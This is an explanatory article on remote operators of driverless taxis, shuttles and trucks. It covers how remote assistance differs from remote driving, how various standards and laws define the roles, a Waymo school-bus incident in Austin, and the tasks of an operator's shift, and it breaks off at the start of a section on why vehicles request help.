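# Remote operators of automated vehicles: skills, certification and team staffing

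## Why vehicles without drivers still rely on people at a distance

Remote operators monitor, assist or drive road vehicles from a place without a direct view of them. Companies that run driverless taxis, shuttles and trucks depend on these operators. Software does the driving, but when it cannot resolve a situation, a remote operator in a control centre (the workplace from which staff look after a fleet) supplies information or permission or, at a few companies, briefly steers the vehicle. The job exists because current software cannot handle every traffic situation that a driver in the car can. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) find in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* that researchers and practitioners agree on this point.

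Driverless services have become ordinary in some cities. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put the world's fleet of driverless taxis, or robotaxis, at 8,000 vehicles in about 20 cities in 2025 (*Autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Most of them run in China and the United States, with some in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. The fleet more than doubled that year, so the number at the end of 2026 is almost certainly higher. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, had 3,500 vehicles in June 2026 (Axios, *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise*, 2026) and roughly 4,000 by October (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). It served 14 cities by September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to data from the state regulator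 (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

Driverless fleets still keep people in control centres, which the IEA lists among the costs that robotaxi firms carry and ordinary taxi firms do not. Siddartha Khastgir and Soyeon Kim of the University of Warwick told an industry conference in 2025 that every driverless service then operating had some form of remote oversight, as Future Transport News reported. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied, as did May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven use remote staff. None would disclose how often its vehicles need them, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), so the most direct measure of how much these companies rely on remote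 staff remains unpublished.

### Level 4 and its limits

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016, the usual source of terms for the subject. From Level 0 to Level 2, a human drives with varying support. At Level 3, the vehicle drives itself under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert. Only Levels 4 and 5 do without a driver. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), summarises Level 4 as driving that the system does by itself within set limits, without relying on a human driver to contain the risk. At Level 5, the vehicle can drive itself wherever and whenever a human could. Robotaxis operate at Level 4, and the IEA does not expect Level 5 in the foreseeable future.

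The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives the vehicle. In the 2021 edition of the SAE standard, the term applies from Level 3 upwards, to systems that can perform the whole driving task continuously: steering, braking, accelerating, and detecting and responding to objects and events. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an ADS is designed to do this. It may cover a mapped city district, a stretch of motorway or a single fixed route, and it may exclude certain weather, speeds or hours of the day, as Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) explain in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*.

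Suppose a driverless taxi is crossing a city district at midday, within its ODD for location, weather and time of day. Roadworks have narrowed the street to one lane, and a worker stands in the gap, holding up a palm to one queue and beckoning to the other. A human driver understands this at a glance. The ADS detects a person, some cones and a row of waiting cars, but its interpretation of the gestures is too uncertain to act on. The taxi stops short of the worker and sends a support request to a remote operator, who looks at the camera images and confirms that the worker is waving the taxi through. The ADS checks that the way is clear and drives on.

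The stop is a simple case of a minimal risk manoeuvre, which a vehicle performs by itself to reach a safe state when it cannot continue. SAE calls this state the minimal risk condition. According to the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), its purpose is to reduce the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not complete the trip. On a fast road, the vehicle has to do more than brake. Aurora wrote that if no remote specialist answers a request from one of its trucks, the truck performs a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

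Motional's reply to the senator describes much the same sequence at pick-up points with unusual traffic controls. The vehicle stops and sends a request with a proposed plan, and the remote operator approves the plan or suggests another. If that fails, the vehicle stays where it is and Motional may send field staff. Waymo's reply, by contrast, states that its vehicles also send requests when the ADS could confidently proceed, and that the ADS resolves the vast majority before anyone has answered.

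Some robotaxis may be able to follow a worker's hand signals without help. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) already listed obeying a crossing guard among the common scenarios that its vehicles handle alone, and gave an odd arrangement of cones as a case for human help. The situations that require help change as the software improves. At Motional, unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now. Motional did not give the total number of interactions, so these shares don't show how far the overall need for help has fallen.

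Automated vehicles will probably still meet some situations that their software cannot handle alone. Engineers call an event an "edge case" when it is so unusual that the software has had little chance to learn it from examples. Mutzenich and colleagues give the example of a trailer shaped like a large dog. A system might classify it as an animal, detect that it is travelling at motorway speed, and make an emergency stop. Developers can train the system on dog-shaped trailers once they know about them, but they cannot list in advance everything that will turn up on a road. People can often interpret a scene they have never met before.

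Under SAE's summary, a Level 4 vehicle does not need human driving to keep risk down, but it may still need help to get its passenger to the destination. A taxi that stops in front of the worker fits that summary even if it blocks the only open lane. Stopping is also not always safe. Mutzenich and colleagues report that the industry disagrees over whether halting is an acceptable fallback when the vehicle comes to rest in a line of traffic, where it may endanger its passengers and the people behind. Somebody then has to get it moving, and a person at a screen can usually do so sooner than a recovery crew.

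### From the sensors to the desk and back

Shi and colleagues describe how information travels between vehicle and operator. The cameras and other sensors produce far more data than a mobile connection can carry, so a unit in the vehicle encodes the data before sending it over the network. Software at the control centre decodes the stream and arranges it for the screens. Waymo's staff see live video from the exterior cameras beside a three-dimensional model of what the vehicle has detected, and they can rewind the recording to see how a situation arose.

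The operator's answer returns to the vehicle by the same route. The operator clicks a button or marks points on the road, which software may join into a path. The workplace encodes and transmits the result, and the vehicle decodes it and passes it to the ADS. In remote assistance, where the operator only informs or advises, the ADS keeps driving throughout and checks the advice against its own sensor data.

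Latency is the delay between an event at the vehicle and its appearance on the operator's screen, and between the operator's command and its effect. Encoding, transmission and decoding add to the delay in both directions. The companies' figures for one direction range from 100 to 300 milliseconds, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator and 80 from operator to vehicle, plausibly because video contains much more data than a command. Worst-case delays are longer, at 333 milliseconds for Zoox and 500 for May Mobility.

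Distance affects latency, but less than one might think. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Waymo correctly notes that its American centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart, and offers this as evidence that network layout matters more than geography. The senator's office notes, also correctly, that operating from the Philippines adds 100 milliseconds.

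How much this delay matters depends on what the operator is doing. Motional's two figures add up to 380 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about five metres, and human reaction time adds to that. This is a serious handicap for someone steering remotely, and the senator's office cites research suggesting that even 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The delay matters much less for the taxi in front of the road worker, because it is standing still. Waymo says the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds". The operator's reading and replying must take up nearly all of that time, so a few tenths of a second hardly change the wait. The senator's office found no research or federal standard that sets a safe limit on delay for remote assistance.

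Delayed video can lead a remote operator to give wrong advice. The companies say the ADS will refuse advice that conflicts with what its sensors detect, but this safeguard has failed at least once. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which recounts the case, asks whether latency contributed but has no evidence that it did, and a human mistake would explain the event equally well. If the connection drops altogether, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox all design their vehicles to reach a safe state without help.

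### From the driver's seat to the control centre

Before a company takes the human out of the vehicle, it normally employs a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and takes over when something goes wrong. Many services are still at this stage. CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026) describes how safety drivers in Singapore also report on the vehicle's performance. London's first robotaxis carry a safety driver because they operate under private-hire licences, which require a human in the car, although Britain had opened a permit route for driverless taxis a few months earlier, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). Mutzenich and colleagues trace how the United Kingdom and several other European countries and US states came to let a remote operator replace the safety driver during tests.

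Cost is another reason to use remote operators. The IEA estimates that the driver accounts for more than half the cost of an ordinary taxi service, and keeping a safety driver in the vehicle saves none of that. A remote operator can help one vehicle and then another. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote operators on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

A remote operator lacks much of the sensory information a driver has. They cannot feel the brakes engage or the road surface change, and they cannot glance over their shoulder. Sound is often missing too, though Zoox gives its staff audio from the vehicle. Researchers discuss the consequences under three headings, which Khastgir and Kim also used in the tutorial that Future Transport News covered.

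Situation awareness means perceiving what is around the vehicle, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator can have a screen full of data and still lack it. Workload is the mental and physical demand of a task. Too much causes stress and mistakes, while too little causes boredom and lapses of attention. Vigilance is the ability to stay attentive while watching for long periods when little happens, and people are notoriously bad at it.

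Moving the operator from the vehicle to a control centre reduces the problem of vigilance but makes situation awareness harder. A safety driver has to stay alert for hours while watching a system that rarely fails, but has seen the last few minutes of road when it does. Waymo's remote operators do not watch any vehicle continuously. They wait in a common pool, take a request, deal with it in seconds and return to the pool. Each request shows them a street they were not looking at a moment before, with a vehicle already waiting for an answer.

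## How a remote operator differs from a remote assistant and a remote driver

In the roadworks example, the remote operator was a remote assistant, because they told the taxi that the worker was waving it through and the ADS did the driving. An operator who steered the taxi through the gap from the control centre would have been a remote driver. Most of the literature uses "remote operator" for both roles.

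Definitions of these roles usually start from SAE's J3016. Shi and colleagues quote the 2021 edition, which defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of information or advice to a driverless vehicle by a person elsewhere, so that the vehicle can continue its trip when its automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. The assistant responds to events rather than guiding the vehicle continuously. Remote driving is the "real-time performance of part or all of the DDT" (dynamic driving task), which includes steering, braking, accelerating and changing gear.

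The dynamic driving task (DDT) covers more than steering, accelerating and braking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, distinguishes the task's operational functions from its tactical ones. Operational functions, such as braking for a sudden hazard, take milliseconds, while tactical functions, such as choosing a lane or overtaking, take seconds. The task also includes sounding the horn, but not choosing a destination.

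Because of this breadth, a literal reading of J3016 would class some remote assistance as driving. Suppose an assistant decides on which side a stopped taxi should pass a parked lorry. Planning a manoeuvre is part of the driving task, and under J3016 anyone who performs part of that task in real time is driving. The industry does not read the standard that way. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) reproduces a list from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an SAE-affiliated group, that counts changing a vehicle's manoeuvre or trajectory plan as assistance. That reading is sensible, but the SAE wording alone doesn't explain why it is right.

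### What "remote operator" means

SAE has no umbrella term for people who work with vehicles at a distance. It avoids "teleoperation" because it considers the word inconsistently defined in the literature. Other organisations have adopted their own umbrella terms, which do not match.

The British standards body BSI (2023) defines remote operations as monitoring, assisting or driving vehicles with remote technology from beyond line of sight. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) also uses "remote operator" for both assistants and drivers. It distinguishes this role from that of the fleet manager, who watches the whole fleet and passes on the vehicles that need help.

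FAME, an EU-funded project that maintains a glossary of automated mobility, uses the title "remote operator" more narrowly. FAME's *Remote operator* (2025) defines the remote operator as a person outside the vehicle who drives it remotely, and FAME's *Remote driver* (2025) lists "remote driver" and "remote operator" as synonyms. By contrast, the "remote intervention operator" in the Commission's regulation must not drive.

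Related terms are also unsettled. Shi and colleagues found that a United Nations discussion paper uses "remote management" for driving, monitoring and assisting, while an academic taxonomy uses it for everything except driving. Roboticists use "teleoperator" for the remotely controlled machine. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, the scope of a standard for slow vehicles on fixed routes, uses "remote support" for monitoring, assistance and, under very limited conditions, driving.

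Readers can easily misunderstand a finding or rule about "remote operators" if they have the wrong sense of the term in mind. Research on how well remote operators cope with delayed video, for instance, has little bearing on Waymo's staff if the participants were steering. The umbrella sense is more useful because "remote driver" already names the narrower role unambiguously.

Standards bodies are still working on the vocabulary. ISO's *Road Vehicles*, a committee draft on human support for automated driving, covers monitors and assistants but not drivers. DIN's *Intelligent transport systems* describes another ISO project, begun in January 2026, to classify the support functions. The United Nations adopted a regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. The regulation's draft referred to remote activities 19 times but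 defined only one, remote termination, according to the database's entry *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*.

### Where the vehicle uses the human's input

Shi and colleagues propose a test that depends on what the vehicle's software does with the input it receives, not on the operator's title, equipment or actions.

One way to distinguish the roles is to divide the driving software into three stages. In the Sense stage, the software locates the vehicle, identifies surrounding objects and predicts their movements. In the Plan stage, it selects a behaviour such as waiting or overtaking, then a collision-free path, then a speed for each part of the path. In the Act stage, a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. A person who gives input at the Sense or Plan stage is a remote assistant, and the automated driving system (ADS) is driving, whereas a person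 who gives input at the Act stage is a remote driver.

At the roadworks, the message "the worker is waving you through" enters at the Sense stage, and "pass the cones on the left" enters at the Plan stage. If the operator turns a steering wheel and this turns the taxi's wheels, the input enters at the Act stage. This resolves the difficulty with J3016, because an assistant may contribute to a plan, but the ADS still checks it and carries it out.

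Having a steering wheel and pedals does not necessarily make a remote operator a remote driver. Shi and colleagues imagine a vehicle that has stopped because it mistook a shadow for an obstacle. The operator uses a steering wheel and pedals to drive straight over the shadow. The software could treat this input only as evidence that the object is harmless, then plan the movement and drive by itself. The operator would then be assisting the vehicle rather than driving it.

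This is the clearest criterion in the literature, but an inspector cannot apply it just by watching the operator and would need to know how the vehicle's software works. It may also be hard to apply where a single neural network turns camera images into driving commands, because such a network may have no separate planning stage that could take in advice. Shi and colleagues developed the framework from published definitions and discussions among specialists, several of them in industry, and applied it to German law. They did not test it on vehicles in service.

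Software can override a remote driver as well as a remote assistant, so the vehicle's ability to reject a command doesn't distinguish the two roles. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) describes "shared control", in which the vehicle checks each steering or braking command and can override one that would cause a collision. The remote driver is still driving, much as someone in an ordinary car is still driving when automatic emergency braking activates.

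Hans and Walter also point out that a remote driver can take over a moving truck shortly before a difficult stretch, drive it through several miles without lane markings and hand it back, which an assistant cannot do. An assistant can only help an ADS that is able to drive there in principle, and they say the vehicle has to stop first. Their point about long stretches is sound, but they overstate the need to stop, at least for Waymo, whose vehicles send some requests while the ADS could confidently proceed. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and the comparison is based on a hypothetical truck route and includes no measurements.

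### Releasing, stopping and sounding the horn

Wolf and colleagues use the term remote intervention for actions that directly change the vehicle's movement, status or visibility to others but are neither advice nor driving. The operator does not cooperate with the ADS or steer. They may release a vehicle to start or continue its journey, bring it to a safe halt, switch off the ADS, sound the horn or turn on the lights. Wolf and colleagues assign turn signals to remote driving because the driving task requires them continually.

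A separate category for remote operators helps keep a company's legal duties from changing each time an operator sounds the horn. Sounding the horn is part of the dynamic driving task, so on a literal reading of J3016, an operator who honks at a pedestrian briefly becomes a remote driver.

Releasing a vehicle is harder to tell apart from assistance, since the operator might use the same on-screen button for both. Wolf and colleagues count approval of a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes as assistance, and permission to continue after a stop as intervention. Their sequence of tasks makes the difference clearer. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator checks whether the reason for the stop has gone. If it has, the operator releases the vehicle onto the path it had already calculated. If something still blocks that path, the operator defines another manoeuvre, by assisting or by driving.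 If neither is possible, the operator deactivates the ADS and the fleet manager may send somebody to the vehicle.

Lawmakers use "remote intervention" in a different sense. French and EU rules include the approval of proposed manoeuvres in the term, whereas Wolf and colleagues call this assistance. According to early draft guidance from the UN working group on automated driving, the group's members had not agreed on definitions. A later proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, uses both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" to mean support for tactical functions while the ADS performs the entire driving task. Tactical functions are part of that task, so the proposal, like J3016, leaves unclear whether supporting them counts as performing part of it.

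### Five levels from Switzerland

Roland Scherwey and Raphael Murri, who led a Swiss study for the federal roads office, developed five Remote Operation Levels based on how much the human does. As with SAE's levels, a higher number means less human control. Sauvain interviewed them about the levels in *When no one is behind the wheel*.

At Level 5, the operator monitors and does not intervene. At Levels 4 and 3, the operator assists the vehicle, for example by helping with an unclear traffic situation or suggesting another route. At Level 2, the operator temporarily drives the vehicle remotely. Level 1 is local remote control. One person can monitor several vehicles at Level 5, but can deal with only one at a time at Levels 2 to 4. The scale therefore separates monitoring from assistance. Shi and colleagues do not, because they think a person can monitor effectively only for something in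 particular, which makes monitoring part of whichever job the operator is doing.

| Source | Assistance, or the nearest term | Remote driving | Umbrella term or use of "remote operator" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 (2021) | Event-driven information or advice that helps a driverless vehicle continue its trip | Real-time performance of part or all of the driving task | None |
| BSI | Information or advice to a vehicle, its occupants or other road users; excludes driving, fallback and immediate safety-critical interventions | A separate part of remote operations | "Remote operations" covers monitoring, assistance and driving |
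| Shi and colleagues | The vehicle uses the input at Sense or Plan | The vehicle uses the input at Act | "Remote operator" covers both roles |
| Wolf and colleagues | High-level guidance; releasing, stopping and honking form a separate group, remote intervention | Direct control of steering and speed | "Remote operator" covers both roles |
| FAME | Outside the term | What a remote operator does | "Remote operator" means remote driver |
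| European Commission | A fixed list of tasks for a "remote intervention operator" | Forbidden to that operator | None |
| Sauvain (Swiss levels) | Levels 3 and 4 | Level 2 | One scale from monitoring (5) to local remote control (1) |

### Four hard cases

The definitions agree about a steering wheel connected to the front axle and about a one-word answer to a question. Between these lie cases that control centres actually face. Applying each definition to four of them gives these answers to the question of who is driving:

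| The operator... | SAE J3016 | Shi and colleagues | Wolf and colleagues | European Commission | Swiss levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| draws a path that the vehicle may refuse | ADS | ADS | ADS | ADS | ADS |
| approves a manoeuvre that breaks a traffic rule | ADS | ADS | ADS | ADS | ADS |
| orders a stop | Unclear | ADS, unless the signal goes straight to the brakes | ADS | ADS | ADS, unless the operator takes manual control |
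| steers past an obstacle at walking pace | Operator | Operator, unless the vehicle treats the steering as mere information | Operator | Not allowed; the operator may only ask the ADS to move | Operator |

A remote operator can do much of the path planning without becoming the driver. Hans and Walter list four ways to assist, each giving the human more of the planning than the last: correcting what the vehicle perceives, working out a path together with it, setting waypoints, and specifying a whole trajectory. As long as the ADS can check, replan or decline the result, and then does the steering, the ADS is the driver under all five definitions.

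Remote assistants can direct a vehicle's movements. After a Waymo struck a student in Santa Monica, a remote assistant called the emergency number and later gave the vehicle directions to move to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. It is less clear whether an operator in the EU may freely draw a path for a vehicle. The EU regulation lets operators confirm a manoeuvre that the automated driving system proposes, change the route or stopping points, or request a slow move to a nearby place.

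**Breaking a traffic rule.** A delivery van blocks the lane, and an automated taxi can pass it only by crossing a solid line. Wolf and colleagues treat permission to cross as assistance that temporarily extends the operational design domain. Under German law, as Shi and colleagues describe it, a vehicle that could continue only by breaking the traffic code must stop in a safe state and inform the Technical Supervisor, the person the law requires to be able to intervene. The supervisor may then release a manoeuvre or suggest another, but the vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger someone.

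Under all five definitions, the ADS is the driver in this case, where that answer is least satisfying. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ADS directed outside its ODD may no longer avoid collisions reliably. For example, if an assistant tells it to enter an area where it had detected an object, the ADS might then ignore the object. They therefore require the assistant to monitor the vehicle continuously until it is back within its ODD. For those few seconds, the assistant has a driver's duty to watch the road without a driver's controls. The assistant may be able to order a stop, but video and command delays reduce the time available.

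**Ordering a stop.** J3016 describes assistance as a way to keep a trip going and real-time braking as driving. An operator who presses a stop button and leaves the ADS to choose where and how hard to brake fits neither description well. BSI (2023) excludes "immediate safety critical interventions" from assistance, so an emergency stop would fall outside it. Shi and colleagues allow assistants to deactivate a defective vehicle on their own initiative, although the paper's definition of assistance, like J3016's, refers to continuing the trip.

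The Commission's regulation lets the operator ask the ADS to start a minimal risk manoeuvre, which the ADS then performs. Wolf and colleagues call the same request an intervention. They assume the manoeuvre is always safe, and note that operators would otherwise need an emergency stop that overrides the ADS.

The Swiss researchers tested remote driving past obstacles with two vehicles that had braked for harmless objects such as branches and plastic bags. The operators took manual control and either steered around the object or drove over it at less than 1 km/h. The study leaders consider such remote driving feasible at up to 6 km/h, roughly a brisk walking pace.

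The EU regulation has the same speed limit as the Swiss scale, but has the ADS do the driving instead of a person. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator may ask a stationary vehicle to move at up to 6 km/h to a better place nearby, and the ADS must perform the movement. A bystander watching the car move slowly around a branch would see no difference between the two arrangements.

### Who counts as the driver in law

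The regulation states twice that operators "shall not drive", once for an operator on board and once for one at a distance. They may stop, move and reroute the vehicle, switch the ADS on and off, and help passengers. The manufacturer has to show that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk, and the approval covers an ADS that performs the whole driving task, so a company cannot make up for a weak ADS by having a remote intervention operator drive. These terms come from the 2022 text, which the Commission amended in March 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet* (2026) describes the new provisions as concerning automated valet parking.

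According to the French ministry, the ban does not stop a person from driving the vehicle with a handheld control from up to ten metres away, with the vehicle in direct view, for maintenance or after a minimal risk manoeuvre. The regulation also leaves traffic law to the member states. Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025, under a five-year ordinance. Shi and colleagues distinguish remote driving from the work of the Technical Supervisor, whom they class as a remote assistant because the vehicle must always do the driving and be able to reject the supervisor's proposals.

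Switzerland regulates both kinds of work in one ordinance, in force since March 2025. According to Scherwey and Murri, an operator who takes manual control at Level 2 counts as the vehicle's driver under Article 35 for as long as they have control. That operator presumably has the same duties to other road users as any driver. An operator at Levels 3 to 5 does not directly control the vehicle and, as Scherwey and Murri describe Article 35, is not made the driver by it.

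A single support request can therefore change the operator's legal position twice. Suppose the operator suggests a path that the vehicle cannot follow, takes manual control for ten metres and then hands control back. If the vehicle scrapes a parked van on the way, the legal outcome may depend on exactly when control changed. Good records would make that time clear. According to the French ministry's summary, the EU regulation requires an event data recorder to store the vehicle's requests to the operator and the operator's inputs.

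French rules distinguish between an instruction and a command. The ministry explains that an operator instructs the system to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, and the system must carry this out while keeping people safe. The instruction may override what the system would otherwise have done, but giving it does not mean the operator has taken over the driving. The ministry describes the system as remaining responsible for the manoeuvre. This responsibility can hardly include paying damages, and the ministry's document, which is not binding, does not specify who would pay them. Although operators who give such instructions are not driving, France requires them to hold a driving licence for that category of vehicle.

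None of these definitions settles liability. Wolf and colleagues explicitly leave it aside and ask only who performs the driving task. A court can use the answer to determine whether the operator was the driver, but not whether a person who was not driving, or that person's employer, caused the harm.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Waymo says its remote staff advise its vehicles but do not control them. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo in Austin, Texas, that passed a school bus while acting on wrong information from a remote operator. The case raises the question of how much the distinction between advice and control matters in practice.

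At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

A stopped Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including one that followed the Waymo, and there was no crash.

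Every definition in the table classifies this case the same way. The assistant supplied a fact at the Sense stage, in response to an event, and did not control the steering or the brakes. The ADS was driving, so in that sense Waymo's description is accurate.

A remote assistant's answer can in effect decide what the vehicle does, even if the company calls it advice. In this case, the Waymo vehicle had stopped correctly, then moved off after an assistant gave it false information about a bus's signals. Waymo's automated driving system is supposed to check advice against its own sensor data. But if the vehicle has to ask whether a bus's signals are active, it presumably has no confident reading of its own to compare with the answer. The check is therefore likely to be weakest on the questions for which the vehicle needs a human.

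It is not known why the assistant answered "No". The assistant was in Michigan, so the extra delay that affects Waymo's overseas centres cannot have contributed. When the NTSB published the sequence of events in March, it had not determined a probable cause.

This case does not explain the others either. The Austin school district had reported several Waymos passing stopped buses since the start of the school year. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to correct their software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a defect in the ADS itself: vehicles that were stopped or stopping for a school bus would in some circumstances proceed before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. The January incident happened after Waymo had updated the recalled vehicles. In November 2026, the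 agency opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

According to the French ministry, the EU's approval rules require the authority that approves an ADS to check that the manufacturer's safety analysis covers errors and misunderstandings by the remote operator. The manufacturer therefore has to plan for a wrong "No" as a foreseeable hazard of the whole system, even though the person who gave the answer was never driving.

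## What remote operators do during a shift

The assistant who answered "No" in Austin was doing one part of a remote operator's job, which may also include reassuring passengers, rescheduling vehicles, talking to the police and writing up incidents. *Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles* (Schwindt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) sorts this work into seven categories.

The researchers had no working control centre for driverless vehicles to study, so they reviewed the literature on control centres for automated vehicles, buses, trains and aircraft, then held a workshop with people who develop automated vehicles and control-centre software. The categories therefore describe a job that German law was about to create, the Technical Supervisor. They still fit most of what American companies now report about their own staff, although no company gives all seven kinds of task to everyone.

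### Seven kinds of task

Monitoring comes first because the other tasks depend on it. The operator follows the fleet closely enough to notice, for example, a message that a shuttle has stopped between two stops, but does not watch each vehicle continuously. They then gather enough information to decide what to do. Schwindt and colleagues recommend that the software sort messages by urgency and add a sound to the most urgent ones.

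The next three categories give the operator increasing influence over how the vehicle moves. In release and deactivation, the vehicle proposes manoeuvres, such as breaking a traffic rule to pass an obstacle, and the operator checks them and releases one. If none is acceptable, the operator can deactivate the automated driving system (ADS) and leave the vehicle in a safe state.

In indirect control, the operator specifies a manoeuvre that the vehicle did not propose, and the vehicle carries it out. The operator might click waypoints on a camera image, draw a path on a map, or mark a corridor within which the vehicle chooses its own path. In another method that Schwindt and colleagues describe, the operator uses a steering wheel and pedals to drive a virtual copy of the vehicle through a three-dimensional model. The real vehicle then plans its route from points along the copy's track and drives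 that route itself.

Direct control is remote driving, for example steering a stopped vehicle around a fallen branch.

Coordination of the fleet includes putting vehicles into service, rearranging the schedule after a breakdown and sending vehicles information about a closed road. Communication includes telling passengers about a delay, asking a passenger to pull a bag out of the doorway and calling an ambulance after a crash. If nobody can solve a problem remotely, the operator sends field staff and gives them the information they need. The last category, other tasks, includes documenting and analysing incidents and switching on a stopped vehicle's hazard lights.

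Three of the seven categories involve deciding how a vehicle moves. The workshop assigned those to a teleoperator and the other four to a dispatcher, though both roles need to communicate.

Wolf and colleagues set out the order of a working day in a diagram of the states a vehicle passes through. In the morning, a field worker unplugs the vehicle, checks that it is roadworthy and switches on its sensors. The remote operator connects to it, which also tests the link, and activates the ADS. The ADS calculates a starting path and waits for permission to leave. The operator gives permission, watches the vehicle set off and disconnects. The vehicle then drives without anyone monitoring it individually. Wolf and colleagues want the whole fleet to spend most of its time in this state. At the end of the day, the operator deactivates the ADS and tells the fleet manager, who may send a field worker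 to collect the vehicle.

Wolf and colleagues started with the work of safety drivers, which they studied through training documents, interviews and visits to two routes. Specialists in teleoperation, vehicle manufacturing and fleet operation then worked out the sequence of steps in regular meetings. They have not yet tested it in service, and they expect software to take over some steps, such as activating the ADS once the connection is secure. In a fleet of thousands, personally releasing every vehicle each morning would leave an operator little time for other work.

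### One support request from start to finish

When a delivery van blocks a driverless shuttle's lane, the remote operator can permit the shuttle to continue, give it a new path or steer it around the van. *A Helping Human Hand* (Kettwich, Schrank and colleagues, 2022) includes a similar example.

When a van blocks an automated shuttle's lane, the shuttle stops and sends a support request. The operator checks why it stopped, using the camera images, the map and the vehicle's own data. Some of what the operator needs to know is hard for software to judge, such as whether the van is about to leave. Waiting may be the best decision if the van's driver is closing the rear doors, but the shuttle needs a way round if the driver has just started unloading a large delivery. The operator also has to check the oncoming lane and see whether any passengers are standing. Schwindt and colleagues suggest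 displaying street names and house numbers, which would help an operator direct a recovery crew to the scene.

The operator then chooses the lightest form of help that will work. If the shuttle proposes crossing the solid line and the road is clear, the operator approves. If it has no usable proposal, the operator sets waypoints around the van. The operator drives remotely only as a last resort, and only if the company and the law allow it. With the lighter forms of help, the ADS can still brake for a cyclist the operator has not seen. Wolf and colleagues note that different situations call for different methods, so an operator who can see that waypoints will fail should not have to try them first.

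Meanwhile, the passengers are sitting in a stationary vehicle without a driver. The operator tells them why it stopped and what will happen next. If a police officer walks up to the shuttle, the operator also has to speak to the officer, because nobody on board is in charge.

Once the shuttle is moving, the operator watches it until it is back in its lane and within its operational design domain, then ends the session. If every option fails, the shuttle stays where it is. The operator deactivates the ADS, and the control centre sends field staff and perhaps a replacement vehicle.

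Finally, the operator records why the shuttle stopped, what they decided and how the situation ended. Schwindt and colleagues recommend automating most of this, and companies already automate some of it. At Aurora, recording starts when a specialist opens the remote assistance software, and the session is tagged with their user ID. May Mobility saves every staff proposal in the vehicle's log and records staff screens throughout the shift.

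Before Wolf and colleagues drew their general diagram, other researchers had charted this work in operator sequence diagrams, one for each kind of incident. Each diagram has a column for each party: the computer systems, the passengers, the remote operator, and outsiders such as the police. Boxes show what each party does, and arrows show what passes between them.

Getting the shuttle past the van takes few steps with remote assistance. The operator receives a request and answers it, and the automated driving system (ADS) continues to do the driving. Remote driving takes more steps. The operator has to check the connection, take control, and steer, watching the result and making corrections until the shuttle is past the van. They then have to confirm that the ADS is ready before handing back control. A second operator may also have to join if the first operator's desk is built for clicking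 on maps and has no steering wheel or pedals. The first operator then has to explain the scene to the second while the passengers wait.

Knowing when to end remote driving is also harder if the cause is less definite than a parked van. In heavy snow, an operator might first look for another route, drive only if there is none, and then have to keep judging whether conditions had improved enough for the ADS to resume. Both diagrams need more steps if a passenger decides to get out in the middle of the road.

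### What makes vehicles ask for help

Apart from Motional's figures on static obstacles, companies publish very little about why their vehicles request help. Researchers have instead catalogued situations in which a remote operator might have to act.

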